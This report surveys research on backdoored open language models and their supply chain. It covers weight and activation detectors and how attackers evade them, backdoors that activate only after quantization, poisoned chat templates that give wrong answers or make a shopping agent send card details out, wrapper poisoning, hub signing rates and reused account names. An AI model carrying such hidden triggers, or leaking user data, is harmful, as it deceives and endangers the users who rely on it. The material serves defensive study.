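A tester who has the original version of a fine-tuned model can look only at what changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this in November to recover triggers without running the suspect at all. The method starts with a subtraction:

change = suspect's weights − original model's weights

It then scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change acts on it. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to boost the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes, of which five are enough:

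adjusted score = (token's score − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation

The method guesses the token with the highest adjusted score. In one model the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. A version designed for detection flagged none of six clean models.

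Khilar then tried to defeat the method. The method still worked on 12 of 14 backdoors when the attacker avoided changing the layers it reads, and on 10 of 12 when the attacker also disguised those layers. A more thorough version of this attack reduced recovery to 0 of 16, though one variant broke half of the backdoors it was meant to hide. Training the model to lower the detector's score reduced recovery to 0 of 2 at every strength tested, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The trigger still ranked first in some of the places the method reads, so a better way of combining those readings might recover it, but nobody has shown one.

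Weight-based detectors also perform worse on larger models. Khilar cites earlier detectors whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (0.5 is chance), and quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tune a model they assume is clean until its internal activity matches a suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, which those prompts don't trigger. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and look for the groups on which the models differ most.

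The method ranked prompts related to the trigger far higher than chance for eight backdoored models, including one that quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the quality of the top ten groups, it scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. When an attacker trained the suspect model to resemble the clean model, the signal didn't disappear unless the backdoor also weakened.

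A person still has to read the top groups and work out what they have in common, so this method has no simple hit rate or false-alarm rate. Haselhorst and colleagues also specified some of the trigger-related groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include similar groups. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an obscure one.

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for adapters, which are small files of weight changes that people download and add to a base model. The monitor checks each incoming prompt and blocks it if it causes a spike in the adapter's activity. Across 75 adapters, it rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a backdoor trigger and wrongly rejected a small share of clean ones.

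The table puts the detectors side by side. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Detector | What the tester needs | Model sizes | Hits | False alarms | Against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call monitor, Pallakonda and colleagues | The agent's tool calls | 4B and 8B | Every call with the one payload | 1.73% of legitimate calls | – |
| High-temperature probing, Pallakonda and colleagues | Weights and a way to recognise the harmful call | 4B and 8B | All six poisoned agents leaked the upload | None in 12,000 trials | – |
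| Leak scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 270M–14B | 36 of 41, and 5 of 6 on insecure code | 0 of 13 | – |
| Token look-up, Hughes and colleagues | Weights, the type of harm and a list containing the trigger | 1B–70B | Wherever the backdoor worked | – | – |
| Neural Sentinel | Weights; a trusted model is optional | 124M–31.3B in the wider study | 4 of 5 | All 17 clean models "suspicious" | – |
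| Weight audit, Pallakonda and colleagues | Original model and training recipe | 4B and 8B | Poisoned weights moved 1.46 to 2.2 times as far | – | – |
| Weight reading, Khilar | Original model and clean fine-tunes | About 360M | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | From 12 of 14 down to none |
| Activation matching, Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, possibly from another family | Mostly about 7B | Ranked related prompts far above chance | – | Signal survived the attack tested |
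| Adapter monitor, Obidov and colleagues | Trusted base model and clean prompts | 7B–13B | 98.49% of triggered prompts | Few clean prompts | – |

### Tests that need provenance

The weight audit, weight reading, activation matching and the adapter monitor all assume that the tester has a clean model. For the two that subtract weights, it's easy to see what happens if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the laboratory's original weights W already contain a backdoor b, and an honest company adds fine-tuning f:

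(W + b + f) − (W + b) = f

If the original model already contains a backdoor, the backdoor cancels out when the copy is compared with the original, and the detector picks up only the legitimate fine-tuning. The deployer therefore has to decide whether to trust the original before relying on the test to check the copy. That decision requires evidence about the laboratory, and a hash or signature to confirm that the reference files came from it.

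The weight audit depends on provenance in a second way, because the auditor needs the suspect model's training recipe to train a harmless counterpart. That recipe usually comes from a model card written by the suspect model's publisher. Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested how much a false recipe would mislead the auditor. Activation matching requires less, since its clean model can come from another family. A deployer who distrusts everyone who has worked on the suspect model could use one from an unrelated laboratory.

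These comparisons are most useful for a fine-tune, where the deployer expects the weights to differ and wants to know whether the change is harmless. If someone claims to offer an exact copy, comparing hashes is simpler and catches even a tiny change. In one experiment, Neural Sentinel's author acted as the attacker and backdoored Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, by changing only about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked.

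The tool-call monitor, the leak scanner and the token look-up work without a trusted model, so they can add evidence about a model whose origin is unknown or whose laboratory is under suspicion.

### Why the detection rates may not carry over

Most of the detectors worked on models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, which covers many of the models people download but not the largest open ones. The hidden behaviours were often crude, such as repeating an insult or uploading credentials with a single fixed command. The researchers also knew what to look for when they scored the results. A real attacker might instead train a model to give subtly bad advice, which is harder to recognise even after the tester finds the trigger.

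Detectors also tend to do better when their inventors test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues reran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and got lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. Their own method, which relies on models memorising the poisoned examples, then had trouble elsewhere. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained.

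Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors, so the experiments can't show how common real ones are. In a partial exception, Haselhorst and colleagues tested published Chinese models for political censorship, which they hadn't planted. On Qwen2.5, their method again ranked the relevant prompts well above chance. This suggests that the method can find hidden behaviour outside the laboratory, although censorship of well-known topics is much easier to guess than a secret trigger.

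The meaning of a scan result also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and a scanner catches 36 of every 41 backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 10 clean ones and, on average, 0.9 backdoored ones, so a flagged model would have about an 8% chance of being backdoored. A model that passed would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance, provided the attacker used a backdoor like those in the experiment and hadn't adapted to the scanner. If clean and backdoored models were equally likely to score well on a benchmark, a good score would leave the chance at 1 in 1,000.

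## Quantized copies and edited templates: does the signature cover what runs?

A signature or a scan is useful only if it applies to the file that runs, and for many people that file is a quantized copy. Suppose a laboratory called Larkfield signs its 40-gigabyte model, Tern-20B. Someone with a gaming computer can't load a model that large, so she downloads a 10-gigabyte quantized copy made by a stranger. She can't check her copy against Larkfield's signature, because nearly every byte is different.

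Quantized copies are common on Hugging Face. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files there in April 2026, and GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the site's quantized models.

### Rebuilding a quantized file

To rebuild a quantized file, an outsider needs every input to the calculation, which Liu and Tsai write as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here T is the quantization process, Q is the file it produces and W is the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the precision of each part of the model. C is a calibration file, which records estimates from sample text of how much each weight matters. M is everything else in Q, including the tokenizer and chat template. E is the environment, meaning the release of the quantization program and the compiler, processor type and settings used to build it.

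In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads over the previous 30 days. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers read the header of one file from each and searched all 198 model cards.

| What outsiders could find | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Everything needed to rebuild the file bit for bit | 0 |
| Source weights and any calibration file | 148 |
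| The same, with a full-precision GGUF in the repository itself | 111 |
| The release of llama.cpp, the quantization program, on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or floating-point setting of the build | 0 |

The zero in the first row reflects what publishers disclosed. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no publisher could have recorded it there in the standard way. The figure of 148 is an upper bound because, for a fine-tuned model, it may count the parent's public weights instead of the weights the quantizer used.

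Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all published by bartowski. They compared the weights one tensor (array of weights) at a time. Using only the inputs disclosed in the model cards, they matched one of the eight files. After supplying two more settings, they matched seven on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs, and five on an Apple computer with an arm64 processor.

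One of these settings is floating-point contraction, which affects how a computer rounds. If a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 and rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both steps at once and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Real differences are much smaller, but the quantization program tries many scales for each block of weights and keeps the best. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program keeps, and so change the codes it stores for the weights.

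The other setting is the recipe, which determines the precision of each tensor. A model card may give the format only as "Q4_K_M", which doesn't fully specify the recipe for the three newer models, because the publisher kept some of their tensors at higher precision than the program's standard Q4_K_M recipe does. The finished file's header lists the precision of every tensor, so the researchers could copy the recipe from there. On x86, this was the only change needed for those models, because contraction was already off by default.

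The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the processor of the machine that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the best matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors. The two extra failures on arm64 were each caused by one tensor, in which the processors had stored blocks of zeros as different bytes with the same numerical value. A failed rebuild therefore proves tampering only if the rebuilder used the right environment.

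Calibration files were also hard to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the recomputed file changed 141 of 335 tensors. A quantizer therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, not just the sample text.

The trial shows that outsiders can rebuild recent, well-documented files. It is weak evidence about the other 194 repositories, because their publisher discloses more than most. Liu and Tsai also exactly rebuilt a model from IBM's Granite family, but the same publisher had quantized it.

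### Why the quantizer's signature isn't enough

If the quantizer signs the finished file, a deployer can detect any change that a mirror or an intruder makes afterwards. But if the quantizer adds a backdoor to Tern-20B before signing, Larkfield's signature on the original and the quantizer's signature on the copy are both still valid. The quantizer could include the hash of Larkfield's weights in the signed statement, but that would only be a claim that the copy was made from those weights. Somebody would have to repeat the quantization to test it.

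Liu and Tsai's version of reproducible builds has four steps:

1. The quantizer signs a record of the inputs: the hashes of the source weights and calibration file, the recipe, the environment and the other contents.
2. An independent rebuilder obtains those inputs, repeats the quantization and compares the hashes.
3. The rebuilder signs the result and enters it in a transparency log, so nobody can quietly remove a report of a mismatch.
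4. The deployer reads the log and doesn't have to rebuild anything.

The deployer then needs only one honest rebuilder and no longer has to trust the quantizer's word about the calculation. This already works on a large scale in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, which can exactly rebuild over 96% of the packages in one release.

The rebuilder also has to connect the source weights to Larkfield. The W in the record is usually the quantizer's own conversion of the laboratory's files to a full-precision GGUF, and Larkfield's signature doesn't cover that conversion either. Liu and Tsai reproduced the conversion exactly for the one repository they tried.

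Honest rebuilders must also get identical results. With contraction turned off, all four formats in one test matched across the x86 and arm64 machines. The change raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Contraction was still on by default in llama.cpp as of September 2026.

Accepting a rebuild that nearly matches can leave room for tampering. In one comparison, honest builds differed in 0.22% of weights, and by tiny amounts. Changing a weight's code by one step, as a crude attacker might, typically moved the weight about 20 times as far, so a statistical test could detect widespread random tampering. But a tester who didn't know the original environment would have to tolerate more variation, and an attacker could then hide about 2 million random edits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

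A targeted attack needs far fewer edits. Liu and Tsai got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the weights for a single word. The edits were too small for their statistical tests to flag. The method worked on two of three prompts, so a near match can't rule out tampering.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve this problem. If an attacker alters m of N blocks and a tester checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

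P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the tester would have to check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

Even an exact rebuild confirms only that the quantizer did the calculation correctly. The calibration file determines which weights the program preserves most accurately, so a dishonest quantizer could look for one that damages a particular behaviour. A rebuilder who used the same file would get the same result. The signed record would show which file the quantizer used, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was harmless.

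The quantization program is another weak point. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes attacks in which a compromised program rounds chosen weights in the wrong direction. A rebuilder with a clean copy of the program would notice the difference, but rebuilders who had all downloaded the compromised version would get matching results.

### Weights that turn malicious when someone quantizes them

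Rebuilding also fails if the original weights were already malicious, and an attacker can make such weights look clean until someone quantizes them. The attack works because many different weights round to the same value. If the quantized values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can therefore move a weight from 0.34 to 0.26 without changing the quantized model.

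The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out how far each weight can move without changing its quantized value. He then trains the full-precision model to behave well again, keeping every weight within its range. The published weights pass their tests, but someone who quantizes them in good faith restores the bad behaviour.

GGUF's main formats seemed harder to attack because the program chooses each scale by looking at a whole block of weights, so nobody can calculate the exact ranges. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got around this with approximate ranges. They let each weight move only towards its quantized value, and froze the weights that matter most for the scales. About 80% of the codes stayed the same, which was enough. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B in the 4-bit Q4_K_M format, with a separate attack for each row:

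| | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without a detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so someone choosing between them by a security test would have picked the attacked one. One set of weights could target nine GGUF formats at once. In these combined attacks, the largest gaps between the full-precision and quantized models were 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for the McDonald's answers and 30.1 for refusals.

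General benchmarks would not have revealed the attack after quantization either. The 4-bit model that advertised McDonald's scored 64.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 66.0 for the original at full precision. A deployer would probably attribute the drop to quantization. But anyone who read a few of the 4-bit model's answers would have noticed the advertising, because the attack needed no trigger besides quantization.

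Liu and Yan (2026) removed this weakness in *AGENTQ* by also requiring a trigger in the input. At full precision, none of the six agent models they attacked misbehaved on the triggered test requests. After quantization, the models misbehaved 76% to 100% of the time, counting only the most successful of three formats for each model and task. An attacker can't choose the deployer's format, so these rates are closer to an upper limit. In one demonstration, the researchers ran the same file at two precisions, and only the 4-bit version made the malicious tool calls.

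*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. The models never confused friend and enemy at full precision, but one did so in up to 85.02% of cases after quantization. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the mistake easier to teach. How well the attack survived depended on the model and the quantization method, and couldn't be predicted from the number of bits alone. Dardini and colleagues conclude that testers should test the final, quantized model.

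These attacks take some skill. Liu and Tsai ran the public code from *Mind the Gap* on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and didn't get a working attack, but they describe the run as preliminary. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can break the attack, but the right amount differed tenfold between two models, and too much made the model worse.

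Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, offer a more precise repair. They run each layer of the model at both precisions on the same harmless inputs, find the main differences and add a small correction that restores the full-precision behaviour. With Qwen2.5-3B, three attacks had made the quantized model comply with 82% to 88% of harmful requests. The full version of the repair cut this to between 0% and 4%. The method needs no trusted clean model, but it assumes that the full-precision weights behave well. It also needs those weights to run, so someone who has only the GGUF file can't use it.

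### Edited templates

The chat template is an easier target, because an attacker can edit it without training anything. A rebuild might not catch the edit. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights in their trial, and their method takes the template from the published file, so a rebuilder would copy a poisoned template.

Fogel and colleagues tested poisoned templates on 18 models. When a question contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. One model, asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, answered "medical doctor" instead of "priest". Without the phrase, accuracy hardly changed. The attack worked about equally well in all four programs they used to run the models, as expected, because each program applies the template before the model reads anything.

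They also gave a poisoned model to an agent that shops online. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models, but only 19% with a third, which often ran out of room while reasoning or focused on the user's task.

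Fogel and colleagues uploaded a file with a poisoned template to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners raised no warning. Those scanners check for malware and unsafe code, but the template contained only ordinary conditions and text. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

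Comparing the template with the laboratory's original would reveal the edit, which adds fewer than ten lines. But honest publishers also change templates, to fix bugs or add safety instructions, so somebody has to read each difference. An attacker can make that harder by encoding the trigger phrase.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack outside GGUF, on templates that publishers distribute with a model's tokenizer, often in a separate file from the weights. A signature on the weight file alone would not cover a template stored separately.

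### When only some files are signed

Models often come with other files that affect their answers. One example is a wrapper, a script that prepares the user's request or edits the model's reply and may read its settings from another file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split an attack between the wrapper and its settings file. They put a hidden marker in the wrapper and hashes in the settings, and the wrapper changed the model's reply only when both were present and matched. Someone who inspected either file alone would have had trouble seeing what it did.

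Arif and colleagues tried this with 15 models, using harmless changes such as adding a banner to the answer. The change appeared in 90% to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 73% to 82% when a signature covered the weights or software package but not the wrapper and settings. The drop is hard to interpret, because signing the weights shouldn't affect an unsigned wrapper. They attribute variation in these rates to how the test displayed, parsed and filtered answers. Their main conclusion, that checking a signature can't reveal a change to a file it doesn't cover, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

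They also say that signing the whole bundle would block the attack "by construction". That is true if someone alters the files after an honest publisher signs them, but not if the publisher is the attacker.

### What a signature must cover

A signature should cover every file that can affect the model's behaviour. A quantized copy also needs a record of how it was made, and no single party can vouch for all the files and that record.

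| What needs a signature | Who can sign it | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, settings, tokenizer and template | The laboratory | A quantizer could start from altered files |
| The complete quantized file | The quantizer | A mirror could replace it |
| Hashes of the source weights and calibration file, the recipe and the build environment | The quantizer | A rebuilder might not be able to explain a mismatch |
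| The result of a rebuild | An independent rebuilder | The deployer would have only the quantizer's word |
| Wrappers, adapters and other added files | Whoever supplies them | Someone could change the answers without touching the weights |

A signature on a whole GGUF file covers the template inside it, but shows only which template the quantizer chose. The deployer still has to compare that template with the laboratory's.

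Current standards don't require the full record. Liu and Tsai looked at several specifications for signing and describing models, including OMS. None required the quantizer to identify the calibration file as an input or describe the environment well enough for someone else to recreate it.

A deployer whose machine has enough memory can avoid depending on a stranger by downloading Larkfield's signed files and quantizing them herself. She can then use Larkfield's template and keep her own record of the settings. She should still test the finished file, because quantizing would activate any attack of the *Mind the Gap* kind already in the weights.

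## Surveys and counts: what publishers sign and what deployers look at

Signatures offer protection only if publishers make them and deployers check them. Surveys and counts give some idea of how often publishers sign and deployers check. They can't show whether those habits are safe, because a deployer who never checks anything may simply not have met an attacker yet.

### What people look at when they choose a model

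Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use Hugging Face models in software on GitHub. They could invite only people with a public email address. They began with random samples, then wrote to people who had been active in the previous six months. Replies came from 7.2% of the 697 publishers invited and 5.2% of the 1,838 deployers. Nearly half of the invitations went unopened.

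One question asked how important various kinds of information were in selecting a model. These are the shares who called each kind "critical":

| Information | Publishers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Disclosure of the base model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Benchmark or leaderboard results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Download or usage statistics | 22.0% | 13.9% |
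| Known organisation | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Likes and other signs of popularity | 2.4% | 8.3% |

In both groups, about twice as many people called benchmark results critical as called a known organisation critical. If the argument for provenance is right, most of these people rank these two in the wrong order. A signature wasn't among the options.

The question was about selecting a model, though, which involves much more than deciding whether to trust it. Size probably came first because a model that doesn't fit in memory is useless whoever made it. The gap between benchmarks and organisations also shrinks when lower ratings are counted. Ajibode and colleagues scored each answer from 0 ("not important") to 4 ("critical") and calculated each item's share of the total points. Among deployers, benchmark results got 10.5% and a known organisation got 8.5%. Many people evidently care somewhat about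 who made a model without considering it decisive.

Reputation mattered more when the survey asked how people verify a base model: 48.0% of publishers and 24.2% of deployers said they relied on the organisation's reputation. The most common answer in both groups was metadata on the hub, given by 60.0% of publishers and 40.0% of deployers. Only 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of deployers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights, and 11.6% of deployers did no verification.

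All of these figures are rough. The percentages in the table imply that about 41 publishers and 72 deployers answered the question, so "known organisation" was critical to 4 publishers and 9 deployers. The deployers weren't a random sample, since about two-thirds of all of them came from the recently active group. Even with a random sample of 72, the true share of deployers who consider it critical could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 22%. The survey also left out people who download a model to chat with at home and never publish any code, and companies whose code is private.

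### How far back people trace a model

Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of deployers had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. For a quantized copy of a fine-tuned model, tracing one step back leads to the fine-tuner, not to the laboratory that trained the base model.

Ajibode and colleagues give two accounts of why people trace a model's lineage. In the abstract, publishers do it for provenance and reproducibility, and deployers for quality and reliability. In the detailed results, legal compliance is a leading reason for both groups. Publishers also wanted to confirm the lineage itself, while deployers wanted to learn about biased data and judge reliability. Neither account lists catching a backdoored parent model among the main reasons.

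People who try to trace a model often can't find the information they need. In the survey, 54.0% of publishers and 42.1% of deployers complained that the details were scattered across different sites, and 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of deployers complained that the creators hadn't documented the base model. Hugging Face metadata is consistent with these complaints. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on the site declared a base model and 7.1% declared their training datasets. The other 70.4% include some models that have no base model to declare.

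Only 22.0% of publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. The most common obstacle was lack of time.

### What popular models have in common

Download counts record what people choose rather than what they say they value in surveys. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 66,909 Hugging Face models by popularity, once by downloads and once by likes, and each time compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%.

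Popular models had longer model cards (a median of 451 words against 234 when ranked by downloads), more code examples, and more links to GitHub and research papers. This agrees with the survey, where documentation ranked high. Reporting test results in a model's metadata made a negligible difference, but this measure misses scores that publishers give only in the card's text.

Popularity and a long model card don't make a model safer. An impostor can copy the card, links included, in seconds. Popular files can also be hard to check. None of the 198 quantized repositories that Liu and Tsai examined recorded everything needed to rebuild its files exactly, though outsiders could sometimes work out the missing settings.

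The study doesn't show whether people choose models by the publisher's name or by their scores. Wu and colleagues measured 31 features of each model, but these didn't include a signature or the publisher's identity. A famous laboratory may write longer model cards and also attract downloads because it is famous, so the cards may not cause the downloads. The publisher may matter, since a program trained to predict popularity on models from one type of publisher, such as companies, did noticeably worse on models from other types. The study is also a poor guide to obscure uploads, because requiring at least two likes cut the sample from 967,002 models to 66,909.

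Popularity seems to have counted for more in the past. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, and almost all said popularity helped them choose a model. One reasoned that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good place to start. Participants commonly picked models from leading companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they expected the training data to be clean. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks.

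The contrast with the 2026 survey may come from differences in the questions, since someone can find download counts helpful without calling them critical. The interviewers also recruited from the users who had uploaded the most models, and these users may choose models differently from ordinary deployers.

### How many publishers sign

The best count of signatures on Hugging Face is almost three years old. It comes from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which compared Hugging Face with Maven Central (Java software), PyPI (Python software) and Docker Hub (container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run). A signature was "sound" if it passed verification.

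| Registry | What publishers sign | Share signed, 2023 | Sound signatures, 2023 | Sound signatures, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% | 68.5% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% | 20.2% |

The Hugging Face rate is rounded up from 0.06%. In 2023, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits had a signature, and only 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. The count covers only models with at least five commits, so it misses those that people uploaded in one or two steps and never changed.

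An unsound signature isn't necessarily a forgery. On Maven Central and PyPI, nearly all the failures involved keys that had expired or that the researchers couldn't find or use. They counted an expired key as a failure even if it was valid at the time of signing. They couldn't determine the causes on Hugging Face because the hub doesn't publish its users' keys, so they relied on its "Verified" and "Unverified" labels. A correct signature might well be counted as a failure if the publisher never gave Hugging Face the public key.

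Developers sign ordinary code much more often. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits, though that figure may include commits that GitHub signs itself when someone edits a file in a browser. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma, Karmakar and colleagues, 2025) excluded those commits and the ones made by bots, and found verified signatures on about 10% of the rest in 60 leading repositories. The rate was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine-learning projects.

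Machine-learning developers therefore sign less than most, but their rate of 2.55% is still about 40 times the rate on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face rate may be lower partly because many people upload models with Hugging Face's own software, which gives them no obvious chance to sign with their own key.

Nobody appears to have published a newer count of signed models for any large public hub. Repeating the old method wouldn't be enough. Hugging Face now seems to sign some commits itself, so a count of "Verified" marks could make publishers look more careful than they are. The newer OMS signatures are separate files, which a count of signed commits would miss. OpenSSF gives no number of signed models for Kaggle's experiment. NVIDIA signs all its models in NGC, but that is one company's decision about its own catalogue.

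### Rules change signing rates more than attacks do

Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked at what makes publishers start or stop signing. They couldn't assign publishers to registries at random, so they compared signing rates in the six months before and after particular events. If a registry's own decision mattered, its signing rate should change while rates at the other registries stay roughly the same. A famous attack should affect rates at several registries at once.

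Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and it was the only one of the four registries with a high signing rate. PyPI removed features that encouraged signing from its website in March 2018, and its signing rate fell. Docker Hub began showing more information about where images came from in September 2019, and its signing rate rose a few months later.

Signing on Docker Hub didn't change significantly after a breach there in April 2019 forced over 100,000 users to secure their accounts. After news of the SolarWinds attack in December 2020, signing didn't change significantly on any of the three registries tested. One explanation is that publishers may worry about an attack on someone else but can still put off signing, whereas they have to sign if a registry rejects unsigned files.

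The evidence for the effect of rules on signing is good but not conclusive. Docker Hub's signing rate also changed significantly after PyPI's 2018 decision, which should not have affected it, so the method can pick up coincidences. Hugging Face had too few signatures for these tests and no signing policy whose effect anyone could measure. Applying the result to model hubs means assuming that model publishers respond to rules much as other developers do. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that many Hugging Face users are researchers, who have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices.

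Requiring signatures doesn't guarantee that they work. Maven Central requires them, but more than a quarter of its signatures failed in 2023. None failed on Docker Hub, because its signing tool checks each signature as it creates it. Schorlemmer and colleagues expect that a registry with both a requirement and a good tool would get many working signatures, but none of the four registries had tried combining them.

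Newer figures suggest that automation can help even without a requirement. PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry, now let a project's automated release process attach a signed record of how it published a package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found such records on at least one release of 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages, but its samples favoured projects that release often. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest release of every package on npm, PyPI and two other registries, and found rates of only 2.0% to 6.6%. Automation seems to reach busy projects first and leave out the many less active ones, which on a model hub would include most of the small accounts that deployers know least about.

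Publishers might resist a requirement to sign their releases. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60% of publishers expected opposition to a compulsory standard format for recording what a model is made from. Signing takes less work than compiling that record, so publishers might object to it less strongly.

### Whether anyone checks

A count of signatures shows how many models publishers sign, but it doesn't show how many deployers verify them. Deployers can check a signature locally without telling anyone, so a hub can't easily count the checks. That leaves surveys, where respondents may overstate how careful they are. People who answer a long questionnaire about model supply chains may also care more about the subject than those who don't. If so, the true share of deployers who trace lineage is below 31.4%.

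Some ordinary software projects publish their settings, which provide rare evidence of actual behaviour. pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the rule on.

The rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those failures came from a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, and 994 of the repositories using the rule had added an exception for that fix. Model deployers could face the same problem if a laboratory signs most of its releases automatically but uploads an urgent correction without a signature. They would then have to contact the laboratory or make an exception, which could let in a release uploaded by an attacker with a stolen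 login.

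## Reported attacks: false publishers, reused names and a breached hub

Several attackers tried to exploit careless habits during 2026. In most of the Hugging Face cases that security researchers reported, someone opened an ordinary account, chose a plausible name and uploaded malicious files. A deployer could have tried to catch the files by checking a signature, looking at the account, scanning the files or running a benchmark. Nobody ran all four checks on every repository, so judging how well each would have worked requires some inference.

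### Old names with new owners

When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name. Unit 42 showed in 2025 how an attacker could exploit this by registering the old name and creating a repository with the same name as one of the publisher's old models. Every program that still downloads that model by name then gets the attacker's files.

How soon users notice depends on what the publisher did before deleting the account. If the models disappeared with it, downloads fail until the stranger uploads a replacement, and the failure may alert someone. If the publisher had first transferred the models to another account, Hugging Face's redirect keeps downloads working until the stranger registers the old name and recreates the model there. Users then receive the stranger's files without interruption.

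Some cloud companies relied on these names in their model catalogues. Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models on Google's computers, lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model can run there. Unit 42 found that several models with this mark came from publishers whose accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container (an isolated environment) it ran in.

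The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Kaggle also offered several models with reusable names, and Unit 42 found thousands of GitHub projects, some of them popular, that referred to such names.

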